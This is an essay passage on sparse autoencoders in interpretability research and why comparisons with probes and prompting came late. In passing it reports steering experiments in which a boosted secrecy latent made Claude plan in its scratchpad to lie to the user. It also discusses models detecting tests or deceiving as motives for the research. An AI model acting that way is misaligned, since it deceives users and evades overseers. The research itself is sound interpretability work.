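# Why interpretability research skipped simple baselines during the sparse autoencoder boom

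## Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and what a simple baseline is

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network works by studying the computations inside it. From late 2022 to early 2025, a large part of the field worked on one tool, the sparse autoencoder. It is a small second network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a short list of parts, in the hope that people can name each part. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025), a review with 29 authors, described the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders as the most popular unsupervised way to break a network into parts.

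Methods that needed less compute already existed for several of the jobs sparse autoencoders were used for. The best known, the linear probe, has been used in language research since 2015. Oddly, the prominent comparisons between sparse autoencoders and these methods came only in early 2025, and the older methods mostly did better.

### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small model in which this list had 512 entries, one for each neuron in the layer.

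Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so reading such a list one neuron at a time, as early researchers did, works badly. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher who sees that this neuron is active can infer little about what the model has picked up in the sentence.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation called the superposition hypothesis. A network may represent more features than it has neurons, where a feature is a concept the model is supposed to represent. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations (a particular mixture of neurons) instead of its own neuron. The directions cannot all be at right angles when they outnumber the dimensions, so an active feature slightly changes the readings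 of the others. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and it stays tolerable as long as only a few features are active at once.

If the superposition hypothesis holds, the neuron is the wrong unit of study. Older techniques such as principal component analysis don't help either, because they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. But the hypothesis is unconfirmed. Sharkey and colleagues write that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature, and that superposition may be a useful picture rather than a true one.

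### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of values $f_i(x)$, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. $W_e$ is a table of learned weights, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. Each $d_i$ is a direction of length one in activation space. A latent is one unit of the autoencoder with its direction, and the dictionary is the full set of directions. It is useful to keep "latent" and "feature" separate because whether a given latent captures a feature of the model is in dispute.

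Training adjusts all these numbers to make one quantity small, the loss:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)| .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the latents' activations and so pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. If it is too high, hardly any latents are active, and if it is too low, far too many are. Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the number of latents active on a token, averaged over many tokens. The loss has no term for whether a latent is understandable or matches a concept that anyone cares about. Researchers hoped that sparsity would lead to both.

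The penalty also biases the autoencoder toward outputs that are too small. A reader worked out a minimal example in a comment under the first report on the method. Suppose one latent has to reconstruct the number 2, with $\lambda = 1$. An output of $y$ gives a loss of $(2-y)^2 + y$, which is smallest at $y = 3/2$ rather than at 2. Later designs changed the penalty or the activation function partly to avoid this shrinkage.

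### Three cheaper methods

A linear probe starts from the same activation and a question fixed in advance, such as whether a text is about basketball. Someone collects examples and labels each one yes or no. Logistic regression then finds weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

comes out near 1 on the yes examples and near 0 on the others. That is the entire method, and a laptop can fit one once the activations are in hand.

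Difference in means is simpler still. It takes the average activation over examples with the concept, subtracts the average over examples without it, and uses the result as a direction. A new activation's dot product with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The direction can also be used for steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. To steer, researchers add a multiple of the direction to each activation.

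Prompting does not directly read or edit a model's activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of detection and steering methods, tests prompting on both tasks. For detection, a language model rates how strongly a concept is present in a text. For steering, a language model writes an instruction that asks for the concept, and the instruction is placed before the user's request. The benchmark also includes a logistic regression on word counts, which needs no access to the model's internals.

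Each of these is a simple baseline, which here means the established method that could do the same task with the fewest resources. Sharkey and colleagues point out two weaknesses of probes. A probe can find only a concept that someone already thought to look for, and because it detects correlation, its success does not prove that the model uses the concept. Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would fix the first weakness.

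### One activation, read twice

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the activation is $x = (2,\ 0.8)$ and the dictionary has three latents, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. There are more directions than dimensions, as superposition requires. The encoder uses these directions as its weights and subtracts 0.5 from each dot product.

The first latent is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. Before the ReLU, the second is $-1.2 + 0.64 - 0.5 = -1.06$ and the third is $-2.34$, so the ReLU sets both to zero. L0 is therefore 1 for this token, and the decoder returns $1.5 \times (1, 0) = (1.5,\ 0)$. The squared error is $0.5^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.89$. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty adds 1.5, for a total loss of 2.39.

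Now suppose someone labels a set of sentences as questions or statements. The average activation is $(2,\ 0.8)$ for the questions and $(2,\ -0.8)$ for the statements. The difference in means is $(0,\ 1.6)$, so on average the two groups differ only in the second entry. A logistic regression on these examples might learn $w = (0, 2)$ and $b = 0$. On our activation it computes $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.83 that the sentence is a question.

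Unlike the probe, the dictionary needed no labels. But this dictionary cannot tell questions from statements, because the activation $(2,\ -0.8)$ produces the same code, 1.5 on the first latent and zero elsewhere. When the probe is given the rebuilt activation $(1.5,\ 0)$, its answer falls to 0.5, which is no better than chance. The example is contrived, and a dictionary with a fourth latent along $(0, 1)$ would have registered the distinction at a strength of 0.3 without anyone looking for it. That possibility is the method's main attraction, but researchers have to test whether real dictionaries contain the directions they want.

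Although sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, researchers still have to label the latents afterwards. Each latent is initially just a number in a list. To learn that one represents questions, for example, somebody has to read the texts on which it is active, have a language model read them, or check the latent against labelled examples.

### Proxy metrics and downstream tasks

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single score for how good a dictionary is, comparable to the test loss in ordinary machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. They instead relied on reading latents by hand, counting how often latents were active, measuring reconstruction error, and using toy models with a known answer.

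Much of the work that followed relied on reconstruction error and sparsity. These proxy metrics measure the dictionary itself as a stand-in for its usefulness, and they are quick to compute and easy to improve. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested how far improvements in these metrics led to better classifiers. They built classifiers on eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, a period in which reconstruction at a given sparsity had improved. Classifiers built on newer designs tended to do slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

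The alternative is a downstream task. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, defines this as a task that can be described without reference to interpretability, such as flagging harmful requests or making a model write about a chosen subject. The team reasons that if dictionaries are ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something possible that was not easy before.

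Not everyone accepts classification as the right test. Commenting on Kantamneni and Engels's post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, one reader argued that even an ideal dictionary, with zero error and a clear meaning for every latent, might lose to a probe. The concept in question might be a blend of many small features, and a classifier restricted to a few latents would miss most of them, while a probe can combine any number of weak signals. On this view, the result is little evidence about the main use of dictionaries, which is finding things nobody had thought to look for. Someone in the same thread conceded the point for anyone interested only in discovery, but replied that a dictionary is much less useful in practice if it captures the model's concepts but misses the ones people need. Kantamneni and colleagues call probing performance a proxy for usefulness, though a better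 one than reconstruction error. I think the objection limits what a lost comparison proves but doesn't justify skipping the comparison, especially where researchers had presented classification or steering as a use of the method.

### What makes a comparison fair

Both methods should use the same model and training examples, and the test set should play no part in choosing between them. The last condition is easy to break. Kantamneni and Engels at first thought dictionaries did better on their noisiest datasets, but they had trained several classifiers and kept whichever scored best on the test set. When they chose on separate validation data, as a practitioner would have to, they could no longer reliably pick the best one. Their published design therefore simulates a practitioner who chooses the best of five ordinary methods on validation data. They then add classifiers built on dictionaries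 to the options and measure whether the test score goes up.

Both the autoencoder and the baseline should also have access to the same labels. This is difficult because the autoencoder's appeal is that it needs none. Wu and colleagues tested autoencoders with and without labels. In one version, they relied on descriptions that a language model had already written for each latent. In the other, they picked the best latent for each concept using the same 144 labelled examples that the supervised methods had. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Labels raised the autoencoders' score from 0.695 to 0.917, closing most of the gap with difference in means, which scored 0.942.

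Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) made this point in a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*. They used a supervised procedure to select and label latents, which brought dictionaries close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. Their complaint about the earlier result is fair, but a dictionary that needs labelled data to be competitive loses its main advantage over a probe, and the user still has to train the dictionary.

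Equal tuning effort is the condition that researchers most easily break without noticing, because people work harder on the method they hope will win. Wu and colleagues tuned every method separately, and chose the steering strength on half of the test instructions before scoring on the other half. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one apparent advantage for sparse autoencoders shrank by more than half once they built a baseline that could also use the whole prompt. A comparison can also favor the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used the layer of the model where the baselines did best, and a reader objected that some concepts might be represented more clearly in another layer, so this choice would hurt the sparse autoencoders more. They agreed in principle but doubted that it would change the results much.

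These conditions are ordinary, and they have lasted beyond the dispute. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, still calls for probes on the original activations, given matched information, whenever the target concept is known beforehand.

### The dates

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge started this line of work in December 2022 with Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, three months after Elhage and colleagues described the problem. They built artificial activations from known directions, using twice as many directions as dimensions, and found that a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the directions. They also found that if the penalty was too weak, an autoencoder could reach a low reconstruction error and still miss the true directions.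 On activations from a small language model, the diagnostic plots looked different enough from those for the artificial data that they could not say whether the method had worked.

Two papers applied sparse autoencoders to language models in autumn 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) came out in September, and Bricken and colleagues published their paper on 4 October.

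| Date | Publication | Months since December 2022 | Months since October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Conjecture's interim report | 0 | |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | 9 | |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | 10 | 0 |
| January 2025 | Wu and colleagues | 25 | 15 |
| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues | 26 | 16 |
| March 2025 | Smith and colleagues | 27 | 17 |

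The lag between a public claim and the first published comparison with the relevant baseline depends on the starting date. The prominent comparisons came a little over two years after the interim report of December 2022, and fifteen to eighteen months after the papers of autumn 2023. The later start seems fairer to me, because in December 2022 the method had worked only on artificial data and there was not yet a claim about language models to test against a probe. By February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues also knew of two earlier studies, both from 2024, in which dictionaries had failed to help on a downstream task.

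## The first dictionaries of 2023 were compared with neurons, not with probes

In the two papers of autumn 2023, Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with four other ways of choosing directions in a model's activations, and Bricken and colleagues compared theirs with the model's own neurons. With one small exception, these baselines were also unsupervised, meaning they needed no labelled examples. The papers could therefore show that a dictionary gives more readable units than other unsupervised methods, but not whether it finds a chosen concept as well as a classifier trained to find it.

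### How the papers scored readability

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* covers two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and its readability scores come from Pythia-70M. Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries on that model's residual stream, the list of 512 numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Their main comparison used 1,024 latents per layer, twice the number of dimensions.

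The researchers used an automated scoring method that OpenAI had developed for neurons. For each latent, they searched 50,000 lines of web text for the 20 short fragments on which it was most active. GPT-4 read five of these and wrote an explanation, such as "legal terms and court case references". GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict, token by token, how active the latent would be on ten new fragments, five that strongly activated it and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a useless explanation scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Scores varied a lot between latents. Among the first five in one dictionary, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

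Two of the four alternatives, the individual entries of the residual stream and random directions, were very simple. The third was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The fourth was independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the distribution of values is as far as possible from a bell curve. This makes it suited to signals that are rare but strong.

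On average over 150 latents or directions per method, the dictionaries clearly outperformed the alternatives in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they barely improved on the alternatives. ICA did this well despite using less data. Because it was slow to converge, it was fitted to only about 4 million activations, compared with 10 to 50 million for the autoencoders.

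Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the comparison was fair. A latent is inactive on most tokens, while a PCA direction is active on every token to one side of a dividing plane, and this difference alone might make the latent easier to explain. So they limited PCA and ICA to the same number of active directions per token as the dictionary, but this closed only a small part of the gap. They also found that single entries of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions, which left ICA as the only serious baseline there. In the MLP layers, which contain the actual neurons, the results were mixed, partly because many latents were never active.

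Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic did study actual neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a small one-layer model. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents, from which they excluded 460 that were never or almost never active.

"Towards Monosemanticity" gave the most weight to human judgment. One author scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The annotator read examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many neurons seem to have one meaning when a researcher reads only the strongest examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

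Latents also did better than neurons in an automated test. Anthropic's model Claude read an explanation of a latent or neuron, then predicted which tokens that latent or neuron makes more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The gap between 0 and 12 is large, even allowing for a single annotator who was also an author. Comparing latents with neurons was the right way to test the claim that latents are easier to interpret, and Bricken and colleagues did it with some care. They also trained a dictionary on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, an early version of the random-network tests that other researchers later ran more systematically.

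### Two tests of editing

The papers' claims went beyond readability. Cunningham and colleagues used indirect object identification to test whether latents allow precise edits. In this task, the model has to complete a sentence like "After Ann and Bob arrived, Bob handed the keys to" with the name that appears only once. They ran Pythia-410M on an altered sentence, then looked for the smallest set of latents that would restore the original behavior when their values were copied over from the original sentence.

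Copying a very small number of latents was enough, and sparser dictionaries needed even fewer. But sparser dictionaries also reconstructed the activations less accurately, which left an error that copying more latents could not remove. The baseline was PCA, another unsupervised method.

The exception is a test of concept erasure in an appendix to one version of the paper. Concept erasure means editing activations so that a concept is no longer available to the model. Cunningham and colleagues deleted the relevant latents and compared the side effects with those of two methods that use labels. One deletes the part of each activation that lies along the difference in means. The other, LEACE, makes the smallest edit that prevents any linear classifier from recovering the concept. On 10,000 passages of ordinary text, deleting latents changed the model's predictions significantly less than either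 method did.

This comparison with a simple baseline came sixteen months before the prominent ones of early 2025, and the dictionary did better. However, a method that removes less of the concept will usually disturb the model less, so the side effects mean little without a measure of how thoroughly each method erased the concept. The test was also narrow, since it didn't cover detection, where a probe would have been the obvious baseline.

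### The case for working without labels

Researchers had a serious argument for not treating a probe as the main baseline. A probe needs a concept named in advance, while a dictionary might contain concepts that nobody thought of. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which used dictionaries to trace how a model produces particular outputs, rejects supervised methods because they "require pre-existing hypotheses". Neurons don't require them, but they are rarely interpretable. On this argument, the dictionary is a replacement for neurons, so it has to perform better than they do.

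Suppose a model has learned to recognize when it is being tested, and nobody suspects this. No one will label examples and train a probe to detect it, even though a probe would probably detect it better than a dictionary latent. But someone browsing the dictionary might find a latent that is active on test-like prompts and wonder whether the model can tell it is being tested.

The most ambitious version of this hope is enumerative safety, a term Cunningham and colleagues took from Elhage and colleagues' 2022 paper on superposition. It means listing every feature a network uses in order to understand everything it can compute. If the list were complete and contained nothing that could support deception, for example, developers would have grounds to guarantee that the model can't or won't deceive. Behavioral tests can't justify that guarantee because developers can't try every input, and probes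 can't because no collection of probes can show that it covers every feature.

Even a list with 99% of the features gives no guarantee, because the dangerous one could be in the missing 1%. Both papers reported how far their dictionaries were from complete. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, a substantial loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. When Bricken and colleagues did the same, the model kept 79% of the layer's usual benefit with their main dictionary and 94.5% with their largest.

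It was also unclear when the list would be complete. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. They took the lack of a bend in the curve as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break up the activations. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one of their larger dictionaries that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. If the number of entries depends on the dictionary size researchers choose, it is hard to say what a complete list would be. Cunningham and colleagues were right to call enumerative safety an ambition and their own work a small step toward it.

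### Where the argument stops working

The argument holds for discovery, but it fails when someone offers a dictionary as a detector or a steering tool, because the concept to be detected or steered already has a name. Both papers discussed these uses. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good dictionary would make it possible to monitor a network for a specific feature and to change the network's behavior in predictable ways. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that their latents were better than comparable methods for precise steering.

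For detection, the probe is the natural opponent for a mathematical reason too. In the standard design, latent $i$ computes $f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$, where $w_i$ is its row of encoder weights and $c_i$ combines the offsets. To use it as a detector, someone picks a threshold $t \geq 0$ and raises an alarm when $f_i(x) > t$. But

$$f_i(x) > t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w_i \cdot x > t - c_i ,$$

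which is just a linear classifier. A single latent used as a detector is thus one member of the family that a linear probe searches. On the labelled examples themselves, the best linear classifier can never make more mistakes than the best latent. A latent could still win on new data, if the labels are few or misleading and the latent happens to match something real in the model. That is a reasonable thing to hope for, but it is a hope about test results, and finding out requires training the probe.

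Bricken and colleagues were very close to being able to do this. To check a latent that responds to Arabic script, one of their showcase examples, they wrote a rule that scores each token by how likely it is to belong to Arabic text. This is easy because Arabic has its own blocks of character codes. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activity and the rule's scores was 0.74. The corresponding correlations were 0.8 for a latent that responds to DNA sequences and 0.55 for one that responds to Hebrew.

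The rule for detecting Arabic script had in effect labelled 40 million tokens. A logistic regression trained on those labels and the same 512 neurons would have shown how much information about Arabic the layer contains and how much of it the latent captures. "Towards Monosemanticity" instead compared the latent with individual neurons. The closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the paper concluded that the Arabic latent would be effectively invisible to anyone studying the model neuron by neuron. That's true, but a probe also combines all the neurons, so this comparison doesn't show whether the latent improves on a probe.

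The correlations also don't quite measure failure, because other latents were active on some of the Arabic tokens that this one missed, and the DNA rule didn't match sequences with spaces in them. A probe would have helped separate the latent's errors from the rule's.

Some tasks fall between discovery and detection because people know what they are looking for but can't get labelled examples. For instance, nobody has a large, reliable set of texts in which a model knowingly tells a lie. A dictionary could be useful for such tasks because there would be no good probe to use instead. It would still have to outperform other methods that need no labels, such as asking a language model to read the text.

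### What researchers already knew about probes

By 2023 the literature on probes already included well-known warnings about how to interpret them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked whether a probe's success shows what a model represents or only what the probe itself has learned. They gave each word type a random label and trained a second probe to predict it. Because the labels were random, the second probe could succeed only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. A probe with low selectivity is poor evidence of what the model represents.

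Bricken and colleagues had a similar worry about their own tools. They avoided some of the stronger classical dictionary learning algorithms partly because these might recover information from the activations that the model itself cannot access. Probing researchers already had a numerical test for this problem.

Other work was closer still. In May 2023 Wes Gurnee and colleagues published *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which trained probes limited to a few neurons at a time on more than 100 features in Pythia models. They already had labelled concepts, the right family of models and a limit on the number of units, so they needed only to add latents to run the missing experiment. In October, in the same week as Bricken and colleagues' paper, Andy Zou and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*, which read and steered concepts such as honesty using directions found from contrasting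 examples.

A contributor to a small part of that paper later explained why the comparison with dictionaries was never made, in a comment under Smith and colleagues' 2025 report of negative results. In 2023 the commenter's group, then at MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety research, tested several ways of finding a concept's direction. Linear probes classified well but mostly relied on spurious correlations, and their directions did not work for steering or erasure. The difference in means worked for both classification and steering. PCA was weaker at prediction but still quite good for interventions.

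The group published these results only as one figure in *Representation Engineering*. The results did not include sparse autoencoders, which the commenter said were just being "discovered" at the time by people including Hoagy Cunningham in the same program. So two groups in one program were working on directions in activation space in the same year, and neither compared a dictionary with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues did test the difference in means, but only for the side effects of erasure. The commenter's recollection, from two years later, is probably reliable about what the group tested but is weak evidence about motives.

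At the time, a reader commenting on an early replication of Cunningham and colleagues' work suggested collecting texts labelled by some property, such as calm or upset, and looking for latents that track it. Another reader, commenting on the announcement of the original paper, asked whether the team had searched the wider academic literature, and noted that most citations in the introduction were to other AI safety groups. One author replied that they had searched, but mainly for work on sparse coding, and that the reader's list of papers suggested "a big hole" in the author's own knowledge. Those papers were about training sparse networks rather than about probes, but the team seems to have missed relevant work from outside AI safety in both cases.

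Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe this pattern in *Mechanistic?* (2024), a short history of the word. In its narrow technical sense, "mechanistic" work makes causal claims about how a model operates, and in a broader sense it is any study of a model's internals. The word also came to name a community. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of language models for years, with probes among their main tools, when a separate group formed around AI safety and took the name "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the word's confusing range of meanings to this divide. In its loosest use it now covers the whole field, including the earlier language processing researchers.

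Despite this divide, Cunningham and colleagues had contact with people who knew probing and linear erasure very well. They thank Gurnee for feedback on earlier versions of their paper, and LEACE's lead author, Nora Belrose, for discussions about experiments. It seems more likely that they saw probes as a tool for a different job than that they didn't know about them. That view was defensible for a paper about whether latents are readable.

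### The neuron comparison, reopened in 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability research company, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that calls into question even the comparison with neurons that the first papers did run. He had started the OpenAI project whose scoring method Cunningham and colleagues borrowed, and that project had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, since neurons in current models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

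Cammarata thinks the field misread its early evidence. He says much of what looked like unrelated concepts in one neuron came from the neuron starting with a single idea and extending to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the thresholds chosen, including how weak an activation can be and still count.

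The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest.

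They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a vague description can be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from random text. Predicted activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. The paper also includes random-direction baselines, the kind of control Cunningham and colleagues used in 2023. This control matters more now, because a capable agent might find a plausible description for almost any direction.

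These results do not directly contradict the median score of 0 from 2023, because the model is different and far larger, the explanations come from agents that can run experiments, and weak activations are treated differently. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activations so that a neuron's strongest examples would not mislead them. Tigges and colleagues concentrate on roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's activations, and justify this by showing that the model works almost as well without the rest. Their case for readable neurons therefore depends heavily on the sparsity result.

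The most detailed objection to that result so far came on 28 November, when *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) pointed out that the figure leaves out the model's shared expert, a subnetwork that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than about 8%. If all neurons are ranked together, it needs 12% to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

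The post also repeats the measurement on 23 open models. In each of the four families without experts, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
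| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Individual neurons may still be readable, but that would not make a prediction easy to explain, since a full account of one token in the largest Gemma model would involve 286,000 neurons. Outsiders have not yet tested the 90% estimate, though inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study.

In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the work but notes that nobody knows whether it carries over to companies' unpublished architectures. testingthewaters also recalls that the field wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate unexpected behavior, including behavior outside the training data. Descriptions that hold up on ordinary text are only indirect evidence that interpretability can do this.

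Work by other groups supports at least part of Goodfire's case. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced which units are responsible for particular outputs and found that neurons are as sparse a basis for this as sparse autoencoders. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron that is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. Its inputs look unrelated, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Cunningham and colleagues used an automated score based only on inputs, which would have penalized a neuron like the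 "John" one. Bricken and colleagues' human rubric did take outputs into account, so ignoring outputs can explain only part of why neurons did poorly in 2023.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same two researchers, then tested neurons on practical tasks against the kind of baseline that was missing three years earlier. It selected neurons without labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. For steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods.

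## The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration and the later steering benchmark

The papers of autumn 2023 presented steering as a use for dictionaries, but they studied small models. On 21 May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic was selling at the time. Anthropic's interpretability team trained dictionaries on the model and changed what it wrote by setting single latents to extreme values. The best-known of these latents represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Eight months later, a benchmark compared this kind of steering with prompting and other methods on 500 concepts, and dictionaries scored less than a fifth as high as prompting.

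### Thirty-four million latents

The team wanted to know whether the method would work on a large model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were active at least once.

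Templeton and colleagues used neurons as their baseline, as Bricken and colleagues had. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, wrote explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and then predicted their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the latents. The latents also did not simply duplicate neurons, since for 82% of the latents sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

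The team also measured how much the dictionaries missed. Sonnet can list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimated that finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with roughly a billion working latents. Several broader latents together can still carry the information, but someone who wants to detect or steer a particular concept may find no single latent for it. A difference in means avoids this problem because it requires only examples with and without the concept.

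### Finding the bridge latent and turning it up

The team couldn't inspect all 34 million latents individually, so they usually gave the model a prompt about a concept and looked at which latents were most active. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active was the Golden Gate Bridge latent, followed by one for the word "bridge" in several languages. When the top latents were mostly for punctuation or syntax, the researchers used one set of prompts about the concept and another set without it, and kept latents that were active on every prompt in the first set and none in the second.

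Those two sets of prompts are a small labelled dataset. In one case, to find a latent for insecure code, the team fitted a linear classifier to the latents' activity on a dataset of secure and vulnerable programs. The paper doesn't report fitting the same classifier to the raw activations, which would have produced a linear probe and allowed a direct comparison for that concept.

There is good evidence that the bridge latent represents the bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks. It is also active on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. On the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article, it was the most active latent in every language the researchers tried. These checks mostly test specificity, meaning whether the concept is present when the latent is active.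 A detector also needs sensitivity, meaning that the latent is active when the concept is present, but the researchers had more trouble measuring this and left it to future work.

To steer, the team clamped latents, which means replacing a latent's value with a chosen number. They split each activation $x$ into the dictionary's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed one latent in the reconstruction, and added the error back. For a latent with value $f_i(x)$, direction $d_i$ and new value $c$, everything else cancels:

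$$x' = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i .$$

On text unrelated to the bridge, $f_i(x)$ is zero, so the edit adds a fixed vector, $c\,d_i$, at every token. Steering with a difference in means also adds a fixed vector at every token. On such text the two methods differ only in where the vector comes from, which makes the difference in means a natural baseline.

Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge latent was set to ten times its highest observed value. Turning up a latent for secrecy made the model plan, in its scratchpad, to lie to the user. Turning up one for insecure code made it write a buffer overflow, a classic security bug. The right strength varied from latent to latent, and the team usually had to go beyond the range of values seen in ordinary text. At a hundred times the maximum, the model typically repeated a single token.

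Anthropic also temporarily let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Sonnet with the bridge latent held at a high value. According to a talk announcement titled *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, the model steered every conversation back to the bridge. This is vivid evidence that the latent influences the model, which the team said these experiments were meant to show. But a written instruction can also make a chatbot talk about a bridge, and the demonstration did not show which method works better.

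### Seven cases in an appendix

*Scaling Monosemanticity* does contain one comparison with a simple baseline, a small experiment described in an appendix. The main text also raises the question of whether the results are more compelling than what older methods could have achieved.

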